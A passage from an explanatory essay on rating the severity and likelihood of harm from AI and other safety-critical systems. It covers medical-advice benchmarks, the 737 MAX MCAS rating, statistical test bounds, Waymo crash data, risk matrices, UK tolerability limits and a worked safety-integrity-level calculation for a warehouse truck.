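In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her other drugs first and then infusing the next dose more slowly. Both plans sound professional, and a doctor in a hurry could accept either.

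In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Their main analysis covered the four tools and 20 of the more recent models. Following a system's advice carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the advice left out something the patient needed.

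In their overall score, Wu and colleagues gave a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. Suppose one model makes 20 mild errors and another makes five severe ones. The second makes fewer errors, but their total weight is 120, compared with 20 for the first. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable when they varied the weights slightly, so the weights don't measure how much worse severe harm is.

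Omissions are especially hard for a user to catch, because an incomplete answer looks like a complete one. In a randomised trial that Wu and colleagues ran with 101 physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI. However, they often left out good recommendations that the model had given them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. An assessor should therefore not assume that a doctor's review will remove most of the harm.

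The percentages are not rates of injury in real clinics, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that someone follows the advice as if it were complete. The automated grader was also strict, and often counted a step as omitted if the answer only implied it. The cases were mostly puzzling rather than urgent, so the results may not apply to hospital wards.

Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. Withholding a system can do harm too, but doing nothing is a weak comparison for most patients, whose alternative to the system is their own doctor's judgement or a wait for the specialist.

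*IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, scores the harm from omissions in medical answers on a scale from 0 to 4, and the results can depend heavily on the question. In one harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five answers and Anthropic's Opus scored 0. In a scenario from the "Golden Hour" group, GPT-5.2 scored 0 and Opus averaged 1.2. A hospital that chose between them by overall average could pick the worse model for its own patients.

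### Harm that is not physical

The physicians who rated NOHARM's cases considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored costs. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework in which a panel of language models rates medical answers, also covers psychological and economic harm and harm to the patient's autonomy. The severity rating of a system's errors therefore depends partly on which harms the assessor counts.

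Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, propose counting psychological harm as well as the physical harm that safety engineers have traditionally dealt with, partly because the evidence about social media has already led governments to regulate it. They would leave out systemic harms, which AI systems cause by reinforcing patterns such as discrimination across a society, because they think current safety methods cannot handle them.

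The practical argument has some force. A hazard analysis works best when it can trace a path from a state of the system to a person who gets hurt. An analyst can at least try to do this for a user who becomes depressed after months with a chatbot. A disadvantage that builds up over thousands of decisions by many organisations has no single system to analyse. But a harm can be large even if engineers have no method for analysing it, so leaving it out of the safety assessment makes sense only if someone else assesses it. The boundary between individual and societal harm is also blurred. When a biased hiring tool rejects an applicant, that person suffers an individual harm that is also part of a wider pattern.

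A European method assesses harm to rights separately. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a May 2026 note by Alessandro Mantelero for the European Commission's research directorate. Mantelero explains how applicants for EU research funding should assess what their AI could do to people's fundamental rights, though the note "does not constitute official EU guidance". Applicants give each right its own rating of low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and how grave the harm is, how many people are exposed and how hard the harm would be to remedy. Mantelero rejects numerical scores and does not average the ratings across rights.

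The note's case for separate ratings draws on experience with data protection assessments, which European law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Those assessments are supposed to consider other rights too, but according to the note, assessors justify their decisions in terms of data protection and pay little attention to the rest.

Averaging the ratings for different harms can also be misleading. The truck could kill workers, and its camera records them all day, which affects their privacy. If the owner averaged the two ratings, deleting the recordings every evening would lower the overall rating, even though a collision would be just as dangerous.

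### One scale or several

Khlaaf takes the opposite approach and puts injuries, discrimination and lost assets on one scale. The argument for this is that if the warehouse owner can afford a fence or software that blurs workers' faces, but not both, choosing one ranks the two harms anyway. A common scale makes the ranking visible, so that workers and regulators can dispute it. It also makes harms less likely to go unrecorded. The military scale has no category for discrimination that causes no lost working days or financial loss, so an assessor could easily record nothing.

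The main objection to a common scale is that it settles moral questions in a table that few of the people affected will ever see. Khlaaf rates discrimination as "critical" only if it may result in mental or physical harm. Suppose that a bank's model turns someone down because of their race, and the person is angry but suffers no mental or physical harm. That would be at most a "consequential error" for one individual, which is one category lower. An innocent mistake in the bank's arithmetic would get the same rating, because the injustice of unequal treatment does not affect it.

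Separate ratings avoid this, but they give the owner less guidance. An owner who sees "high" for both privacy and equal treatment still has to decide which to deal with first. And an assessor who combines likelihood, reach and gravity into one word without using numbers is still weighing them against each other, but less openly.

It seems better to rate different kinds of harm separately and let the worst rating decide whether the deployment needs more work. Part of this is already normal practice. On the military scale, a hazard is catastrophic if it meets any one of the criteria for death, environmental damage or monetary loss, and a low rating on one cannot offset a high rating on another. The owner would then still have to choose explicitly between a fence and blurred faces, and give reasons for the choice.

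### Small harms to many people

AI services can have millions of users, and severity scales differ in how much weight they give to the number of people harmed. ISO's example method for cars is based on the injuries to a single person. The military scale raises the rating when an accident may put three people in hospital, and Khlaaf rates a consequential error as more severe when it affects many people than when it affects a few.

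Adding up small harms can give strange results. Suppose a billing program overcharges ten million customers by a dollar each. The total is $10 million, so an assessor who borrowed the military thresholds would put the error in the same category as a death. Rating it by what each customer loses would make it negligible, despite the large total. A total is still meaningful for money, because the company can pay it back, but a total of annoyances is harder to interpret. In the illustrative example, the photo album misses 1,000 people a year, and those 1,000 small annoyances are not equivalent to one broken leg.

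The number of users matters more when some people are more vulnerable than others. A wrong answer about a painkiller may be harmless to almost everyone who reads it but dangerous to someone with kidney disease. If it seriously harms one reader in a million, a service with ten million readers will seriously harm about ten people, and an assessment based on the typical reader would miss them.

Small harms can also fall repeatedly on the same person. One unfair rejection by an employer is a setback, but if a hundred employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects once may be rejected by all of them and stay out of work for years. An assessor should therefore record both how badly the system could hurt the worst-affected person and how many people it could hurt. Mantelero's method covers both gravity and reach, but someone who reads only the final level cannot tell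 which produced it.

### How a rating went wrong on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a function called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS played a central part in the crashes of a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019. The crashes killed more than 300 people, according to CNN's *Boeing didn't adequately plan for pilot response to 737 Max system failures* (2019).

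Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as "major", according to *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a post on the aviation blog Satcom Guru that cites the final report on the Lion Air crash. In the FAA's present guide, that category covers failures that significantly increase the crew's workload and may cause some injuries. The post argues that the next category up, "hazardous", would have required a fail-safe design with two channels. MCAS instead relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

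The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond to it in a certain way. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments with what happened in the two cockpits, and found that the crews had not responded as assumed. The board's chairman said, in remarks quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that the pilots faced several alarms and alerts at the same time. The NTSB also criticised the FAA because its guidance on pilots' responses did not adequately consider how multiple alerts could affect pilots. It left judgement of the pilots' own actions to the accident investigations.

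The rating also depended on MCAS's authority, meaning how far it could move the plane's controls. A pilot could probably correct a single nose-down command, but MCAS could reset and repeat it. Satcom Guru argues that this repetition gave a malfunctioning MCAS practically unlimited authority, so the malfunction should have been rated "hazardous". In its later review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the trim (the setting that holds the nose up or down) as separate safety issues.

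Aviation's categories make this kind of mistake easier because they combine the harm with the crew's ability to cope, so assessors who are too optimistic about the pilots will rate the severity too low. ISO 26262 grades controllability, the chance that someone can still avoid the harm, separately from severity. When NHTSA doubted that drivers would be ready to take over from a lane-keeping system, it could leave the severity of a crash at S3 and change only the controllability. For a sudden loss of the system, assuming an inattentive driver raised the overall grade by two steps. Carmakers can still be too optimistic about drivers, but a reviewer can see that assumption in the controllability grade and challenge it.

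## Estimating how likely the harm is

To judge the risk, an assessor has to estimate how often the harm will happen as well as how severe it would be. Serious accidents are usually too rare for an assessor to estimate their frequency by counting them. If a warehouse has run one truck for three years without a death, its operator can't tell from that record whether to expect a death every fifty years or every thousand. Engineers therefore split the probability of harm into factors they can estimate separately.

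Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first car that lets the driver stop watching the road. For a short-lived scenario, such as another car cutting in, they multiply four factors:

Rate of injury = rate of the scenario × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

The same calculation for the truck, with its illustrative numbers and death as the outcome, looks like this:

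| Factor | On the truck | Running total for a year |
|---|---|---|
| How often the situation arises | 1,000 meetings with a worker | 1,000 meetings |
| How often the AI errs in it | 1 meeting in 1,000 | 1 miss |
| How often the worker cannot get clear | 1 miss in 10 | 0.1 collisions |
| How often the collision kills | 1 collision in 20 | 0.005 deaths |

At 0.005 deaths a year, one truck would kill someone about once every 200 years, and a company with 200 such trucks should expect one death a year. The other 19 in 20 collisions would cause 0.095 injuries per truck each year, or about one every ten and a half years.

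Each factor needs its own data. BMW's engineers took the rate of a scenario from customers' cars, the chance of a collision from approximations or simulations, and the chance of an injury from accident statistics and simulated crashes. The warehouse's staff can count meetings in a week, but with one collision every ten years, they will never have enough collisions to learn that one in 20 is fatal. They have to take that figure from accidents elsewhere, perhaps with heavier or faster trucks. Errors in the factors also multiply. If the last three could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be between about 0.0006 and 0.04 deaths a year.

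Even a rough estimate is useful before the system is built, because engineers can start from an acceptable rate of harm and calculate how often the system may fail. In one of BMW's worked examples, whose numbers are also illustrative, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours of driving. The example assumes that a car that fails to react always crashes and that one crash in ten is fatal. If the engineers allow one death in a billion hours from this scenario, the car may fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters. For the truck, an owner willing to accept one death in 2,000 truck-years would need a detector that misses at most one worker in 10,000.

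### When the factors depend on each other

The multiplication is exact only if each factor is measured on the cases left over from the step before. The "one in ten" must be the share of *missed* workers who can't get clear. An assessor who uses the share for workers in general is assuming that missed workers are just as likely to get clear as anyone else.

That assumption can easily fail. Suppose the owner gets the figure from a drill with alert, standing volunteers, but the workers the detector misses are mostly crouching with their backs to the truck, and half of them can't get clear. The estimate should then be 0.025 deaths a year, five times higher. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. Treating the two distances as independent would underestimate the risk.

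Dependence matters even more when engineers rely on a backup. If the truck's camera and a laser scanner each miss one worker in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same worker once in a million encounters. But if a rack hides a worker from both sensors once in 10,000 encounters, both will miss the same worker about 100 times as often. In another of BMW's examples, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. After 1,000 test encounters in which the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, the engineers can estimate that at least two sensors will miss the same pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing the car as a whole, without data on each sensor, would take about 100 times as many encounters to reach a similar estimate. The smaller test is enough only if the sensors fail independently, so BMW's method also looks for weak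 influences that several sensors share.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) discusses an experiment on ordinary software in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that suggests the input is hard and the next version will fail on it too. For example, a worker half-hidden behind a pallet is hard for most sensors to detect.

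A test of reasonable length also can't show whether the versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

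Researchers who study volcanoes, floods and earthquakes divide risk differently, into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies this division to AI. The hazard is the source of potential harm. An analysis of it often includes its size and probability, so the term covers more than it does in Guide 51. Exposure means the people and property that the hazard could affect, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to it. A government can't stop an eruption, but it can lower exposure by refusing building permits near the volcano, or lower vulnerability by preparing shelters and evacuation plans.

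Zanotti and colleagues argue that the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, is not enough for assessing and reducing the risks of AI. This definition gives the size of a risk but not its source, so two systems could have the same score and need different remedies. A system that recommends videos may do little harm to any one user, but it influences everyone on a large platform. A social robot in a care home reaches few people and rarely hurts anyone physically, but its users may be unusually easy to deceive or upset.

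They present this as a further analysis of risk, not a rival definition, and a careful assessor who uses the two-factor formula already counts some of it. For example, the truck's 1,000 meetings a year are a measure of exposure. Vulnerability is the more useful addition, because the truck calculation averages it across workers. Suppose that 20 workers meet the truck equally often, and one of them has a bad knee and gets clear of it only half the time. If the group as a whole fails to get clear one time in ten, that worker bears a quarter of the total risk of death. An owner who knows this can move that worker to another job, which might do more good than a better detector.

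Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that "vulnerability" is a loose term. It can include both how well a person can avoid a collision and how badly a collision would hurt them. An engineer who needs numbers will find it easier to estimate these separately.

The companion paper *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024) adds that sometimes nobody can put a meaningful probability on any of the three components, especially for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. An assessor should then say that the probability is unknown, because a made-up figure would look as reliable in the table as a measured one.

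### Random and systematic failure

Hardware such as a brake valve fails at random, at rates that engineers can look up in databases. Software failures are systematic, which means that every copy of a program will fail in the same circumstances. Butler and Finelli point out that these failures look random only because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order.

BMW's engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures from data on the components. For programming faults, they rely on prescribed development methods because no statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted. They treat the limits of the car's perception as a third category, which they measure with experiments and simulate under varying conditions.

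A trained detector belongs in that third category. If it misses a crouching worker in one image, it will normally miss the same worker in the same image again. Its miss rate therefore depends on both the detector and the mix of situations it encounters. Suppose it misses one standing worker in 2,000 and one crouching worker in 20. If ten of the truck's 1,000 meetings are with crouching workers, it will miss about one worker a year, as in the example so far. Then the owner moves fast-selling goods to the bottom shelves, and 200 of the 1,000 meetings are with crouching workers. With the same software, the detector now misses about ten workers a year. Even if crouching workers get clear as easily as the rest, the expected deaths rise tenfold, to about 0.05 a year.

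Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary programs, whose reliability is always specific to an environment. In 1993 they knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment was for software, so testing a program in one environment could not predict its reliability in another. Engineers can now do a little better for a detector. They can measure its miss rate separately for different postures, lighting and distances, then weight the rates by how often each condition occurs, but this works only for conditions that someone has thought of.

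Changing the model also makes earlier measurements less reliable. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a specific task) makes earlier validation obsolete because it changes the model's internal numbers and hence its behaviour. Old results may still help engineers decide what to test, but they can't replace testing the new model.

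### What a clean test can show

Suppose that workers walk past the truck n times in a test and the detector never misses. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

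p ≈ 3/n

About 3,000 encounters without a miss therefore support a claim of no more than one miss in 1,000. One truck would take three years to collect them in ordinary work, and 36 trucks would take a month. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the owner would need about 4,700 encounters with only that one miss to support the same claim.

The 95% means that a detector worse than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run, not that there is a 95% chance the detector is good enough. A detector that misses exactly one worker in 1,000 would fail the test 95% of the time, and even one ten times better would fail about a quarter of the time, so an owner who wants to pass should buy a detector far better than the target.

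Assessors also need to check whether the trials were independent. Three thousand passes by the same five people on one afternoon provide much less information than 3,000 independent passes would. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that successive decisions by a car's safety monitor may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation. They also show that vague records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. If a log records only that a truck made four errors in 50,000 decisions, assessors can't tell whether it braked for shadows or failed to detect workers, which is much more dangerous.

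Testing alone is an impractical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single system that just met it would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure.

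Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who knows nothing about a program beforehand and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. That person would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving even odds that it will last another billion.

Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so developers can run far more simulated tests. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this but warned that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. For a detector, a billion simulated encounters give a very tight bound on the miss rate in the simulator, but the real miss rate could be different if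 simulated workers don't look enough like real ones.

### Using what engineers knew before the test

The 3/n rule leaves out everything engineers knew about the system before they tested it. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which the assessor updates with the test results. But when a test produces no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and few people could defend every detail of that shape.

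Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative version that requires much less. The assessor only has to state a confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal, ε, and a floor below which no real system could go. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, for any p above the goal, is then at least

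θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the truck's engineers are 90% confident, before any test, that the detector misses no more than one worker in 10,000. They would then need about 830 clean encounters, instead of the 3,000 that the simple rule requires, to be 95% confident in the weaker claim that it misses no more than one in 1,000. If they were only 10% confident at the start, they would need about 5,700. No number of clean encounters would support a claim stricter than one in 10,000, because the engineers have stated no belief about how far below that the rate might be.

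The saving depends on whether the engineers' 90% confidence is justified. Past success is weak support for it. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper requires eight successes in a row with the same development method before someone who starts from ignorance can be 90% sure of the next one. Here a success means a detector that misses no more than one worker in 10,000, and confirming that by testing would take 30,000 encounters without a miss for each product. Zhao and colleagues suggest a better basis for confidence, a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that engineers can verify by conventional means, and the truck's laser scanner could be one. The argument is much more convincing for a truck with such a scanner than for a detector working alone.

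The method also shows how much new evidence is needed after a software update. In an example about driverless cars, 69 million miles without a death are enough to support a claim about the old version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, all those miles still count. If the assessor is only 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged car is moved to a new city.

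### How far the evidence on driverless cars reaches

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the distance with their conservative method. They got 69 million miles for an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for one who was 10% confident.

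In 2016 no company was close to such distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered about 271 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Severity | Waymo's reported reduction | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
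|---|---|---|---|
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 82% (357 fewer) | About 435 | About 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% (55 fewer) | About 58 | About 3 |

The last two columns follow from the reported reductions. The difference in airbag crashes is far too large to be due to chance. The result for serious injuries is also strong, although it is based on only about three crashes. The 95% upper bound for a count of three is about eight, which would still be about 87% below the human figure.

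Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, who would have had about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate. Even without a single death, the total falls just short of the 275 million miles needed to support the claim, and Waymo's summary counts fatal crashes together with serious ones. If the cars' death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, showing the improvement would take about 5 billion miles by the RAND calculation, nearly 20 times what Waymo had driven.

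It is reasonable to expect cars with 95% fewer serious crashes to kill fewer people, but this assumes that the same share of serious crashes is fatal for driverless cars and human drivers. Assumptions like this fail when factors depend on each other. A driverless car doesn't drink or speed, so its few serious crashes may be milder than human ones. But its failures are systematic, and an update could introduce a fault to the whole fleet at once. Past miles provide little evidence about the risk from such a fault, because the cars drove them before it existed.

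Waymo also made the comparison itself, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. According to Quartz, the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results are good evidence about such roads but weak evidence about a snowy mountain pass. The software and the list of cities also changed over the 271 million miles, so the results don't measure a single unchanged system.

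## Deciding how much assurance the risk requires

Once assessors have a severity and a likelihood for each harm, someone has to decide whether the risk is low enough and, if it isn't, how dependable the safeguards must be. Assurance is the work and evidence that justify relying on a safeguard, and engineers demand more of it where the risk is greater. For the warehouse truck, the risk to judge is 0.005 deaths a year, an illustrative figure.

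### The risk matrix

Most organisations combine the two ratings in a table called a risk matrix. The assessor picks the row for the likelihood and the column for the severity, and reads off a level of risk. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), reproduces the matrix from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
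|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The truck kills someone about once in 200 years and injures someone about once in 10.5 years. An assessor might call the death "remote" and the injuries "occasional", which makes the death a serious risk and the injuries a medium one. The photo album's missed pictures are frequent but negligible, so they are also a medium risk.

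The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using a risk matrix for rough screening early in a project, to find the issues that need proper analysis. Later, the level of risk can determine how senior the manager who accepts it must be, so that senior managers see the worst risks without being overwhelmed by the rest.

### Ranking errors and guessed likelihoods

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Suppose each band on a matrix covers a factor of ten. One accident happens every 11 years and kills nine people, and another happens every 90 years and kills one. Both fall in the bands for 10 to 100 years and one to nine deaths, so they get the same rating, although the first kills about 74 times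 as many people a year.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. An accident that kills ten people every 90 years may get a higher rating than one that kills nine every 11 years, because it falls in a higher severity band, even though it kills only about a seventh as many people a year.

Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. For these, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning worse than choosing at random. Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, each scale is split in half, and every hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both scales is in the lower half of each, so the matrix rates it low, and its risk (the product) is 0.14. A hazard that scores 0.65 on one scale and 0.10 on the other is in the upper half of one, so it gets a medium rating, but its risk is only 0.065. Among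 these hazards, every "low" risk is greater than every "medium" one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such patterns are common, because many activities combine frequent small harms with rare large ones.

Leveson's main complaint is that the likelihoods are often guesses. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had backups and the developers wrote the software rigorously. Backups protect against parts wearing out but not against design errors, which identical copies share. The assessment also gave a fairly low likelihood to a loss of external communications, even though such a loss had contributed to a 1994 friendly-fire accident involving Black Hawks. In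 another case, a navy put a new vessel into service based on its official assessment and ignored an analysis that used STPA, Leveson's own method. Within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine, in a way that Leveson thinks resembles a scenario from the STPA analysis.

These anecdotes come from the inventor of a rival method, and they can't show how often matrices mislead people. Leveson knows of no scientific evaluation of the matrices' accuracy, which is a reason for caution about such a widely used tool.

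Leveson suggests replacing likelihood in the risk matrix with the strength of the available controls. The strongest controls eliminate a cause by design, weaker ones reduce it or detect it in time, and the weakest rely on training and procedures. This ranking is useful early in a design, when nobody has failure data, but it doesn't account for how often people need the control. Training may be enough for a hazard that a worker meets once in a career but not for one the worker meets every day. Yoo and Gregorian (2021) also try to improve the matrix with STPA in *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix*.

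Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as useful for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data, though he grants that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to Cox, he objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper was a poor example and that it lacked proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would help assessors agree on a category, but they would not prevent the errors in the examples above, which come from sorting numbers into bands even though every boundary is exact.

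The Ministry of Defence sensibly considers matrices good for comparing issues within one system, but not for judging absolute risk or checking numerical targets. It also warns that people who know the matrix may skew their estimates to avoid scrutiny, and that splitting one accident into several makes each look less risky. The truck's owner can therefore use a matrix to decide to look at fatal collisions before dented racks, but needs a limit to decide whether 0.005 deaths a year is too many.

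### How much risk is tolerable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes such limits. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In its 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk and the public had too little information to form one. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the present limits, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, explains what each region requires:

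| Region | One person's risk of death in a year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow relevant, up-to-date good practice |

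HSE calls these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". For example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, under which the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year.

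If 20 workers share the truck's risk equally, each has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being killed by it in a year. That is in the tolerable region, but the risk from this one truck is three times the overall risk in farming and forestry. The average also understates the risk to the worker with a bad knee, who bears a quarter of the total and so has a 1 in 800 chance, which is over the limit.

In the tolerable region, an employer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase gets its legal meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The employer has to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five people from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending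 it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

The truck falls between these. A measure that removed its whole risk for ten years would prevent 0.05 deaths. If the owner values preventing a death at £2 million, an invented figure, the benefit is £100,000, leaving injuries aside. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that cost £150,000. Under ALARP the owner would probably have to pay, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. HSE offers no formula for what counts as gross disproportion, but allows the disproportion to be larger when the initial risk is larger.

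HSE's inspectors rarely need such calculations, because they usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. As with some other new technologies, many uses of AI have no established good practice to compare with, so the employer has to argue from first principles.

### A safety integrity level for the truck

Before engineers can use a limit on a person's total risk to decide how reliable one safeguard has to be, they need to give each hazard a justified share of that total. The *ALARP Framework* (2019) from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, explains why. A worker who faces 100 hazards, each with a 1 in a million chance of death, has a total risk of 1 in 10,000, although every hazard looks broadly acceptable on its own. Without that justification, an assessor could make any danger appear acceptable by dividing it into small enough parts.

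Offshore oil and gas companies often tolerate losing a main safety function, such as an escape route, once in 10,000 years, and typically allow a single hazardous event that could cause that loss once in 100,000 years (Lundteigen 2026, *Functional Safety*). Suppose the truck's owner borrows the stricter number and accepts 1 death from collisions in 100,000 years. If 20 workers share that risk equally, each has a 1 in 2 million chance per year of being killed in a collision, which leaves room for the risk from the warehouse's other hazards.

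The owner plans to add a laser scanner that stops the truck when the detector has missed someone. The scanner's job is a safety function, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL):

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per billion hours (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
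| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The calculation is short:

Required risk reduction = 0.005 ÷ 0.00001 = 500

Allowed chance of failure = 1 ÷ 500 = 0.002

A chance of 0.002, or 1 in 500, is in the SIL 2 band. The truck needs the scanner about once a year, which is the border between the two columns. Lundteigen would count this as high demand, while Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of safety equipment, counts it as low. The resulting level is the same either way, because a limit of 0.002 dangerous failures a year is about 230 per billion hours, which is also SIL 2.

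The right-hand column applies to the detector because the truck relies on it 1,000 times a year. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector misses once a year on average, or about 114,000 times per billion hours. That is more than ten times too many even for SIL 1, although the same miss rate would count as SIL 2 in the left-hand column.

The starting figure of 0.005 deaths assumes that the detector picks up 999 workers in 1,000, which some assessors would not accept. In layers of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, an ordinary control system gets credit for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, because anything better would have to meet the requirements for a SIL. Under that rule, the truck would need its scanner 100 times a year. The scanner would still have to meet SIL 2, because the right-hand column limits how often it fails dangerously, regardless of how often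 the truck needs it.

The SIL 2 requirement is uncertain. The earlier estimate ranged from about 0.0006 to 0.04 deaths a year, so the risk may need to be reduced by a factor of anywhere from about 60 to 4,000, which covers SIL 1 to SIL 3. Relaxing the target to 1 in 10,000 would also lower the requirement to SIL 1. Because an owner can justify a cheaper scanner by adjusting these assumptions, a reviewer should check them before evaluating the scanner.

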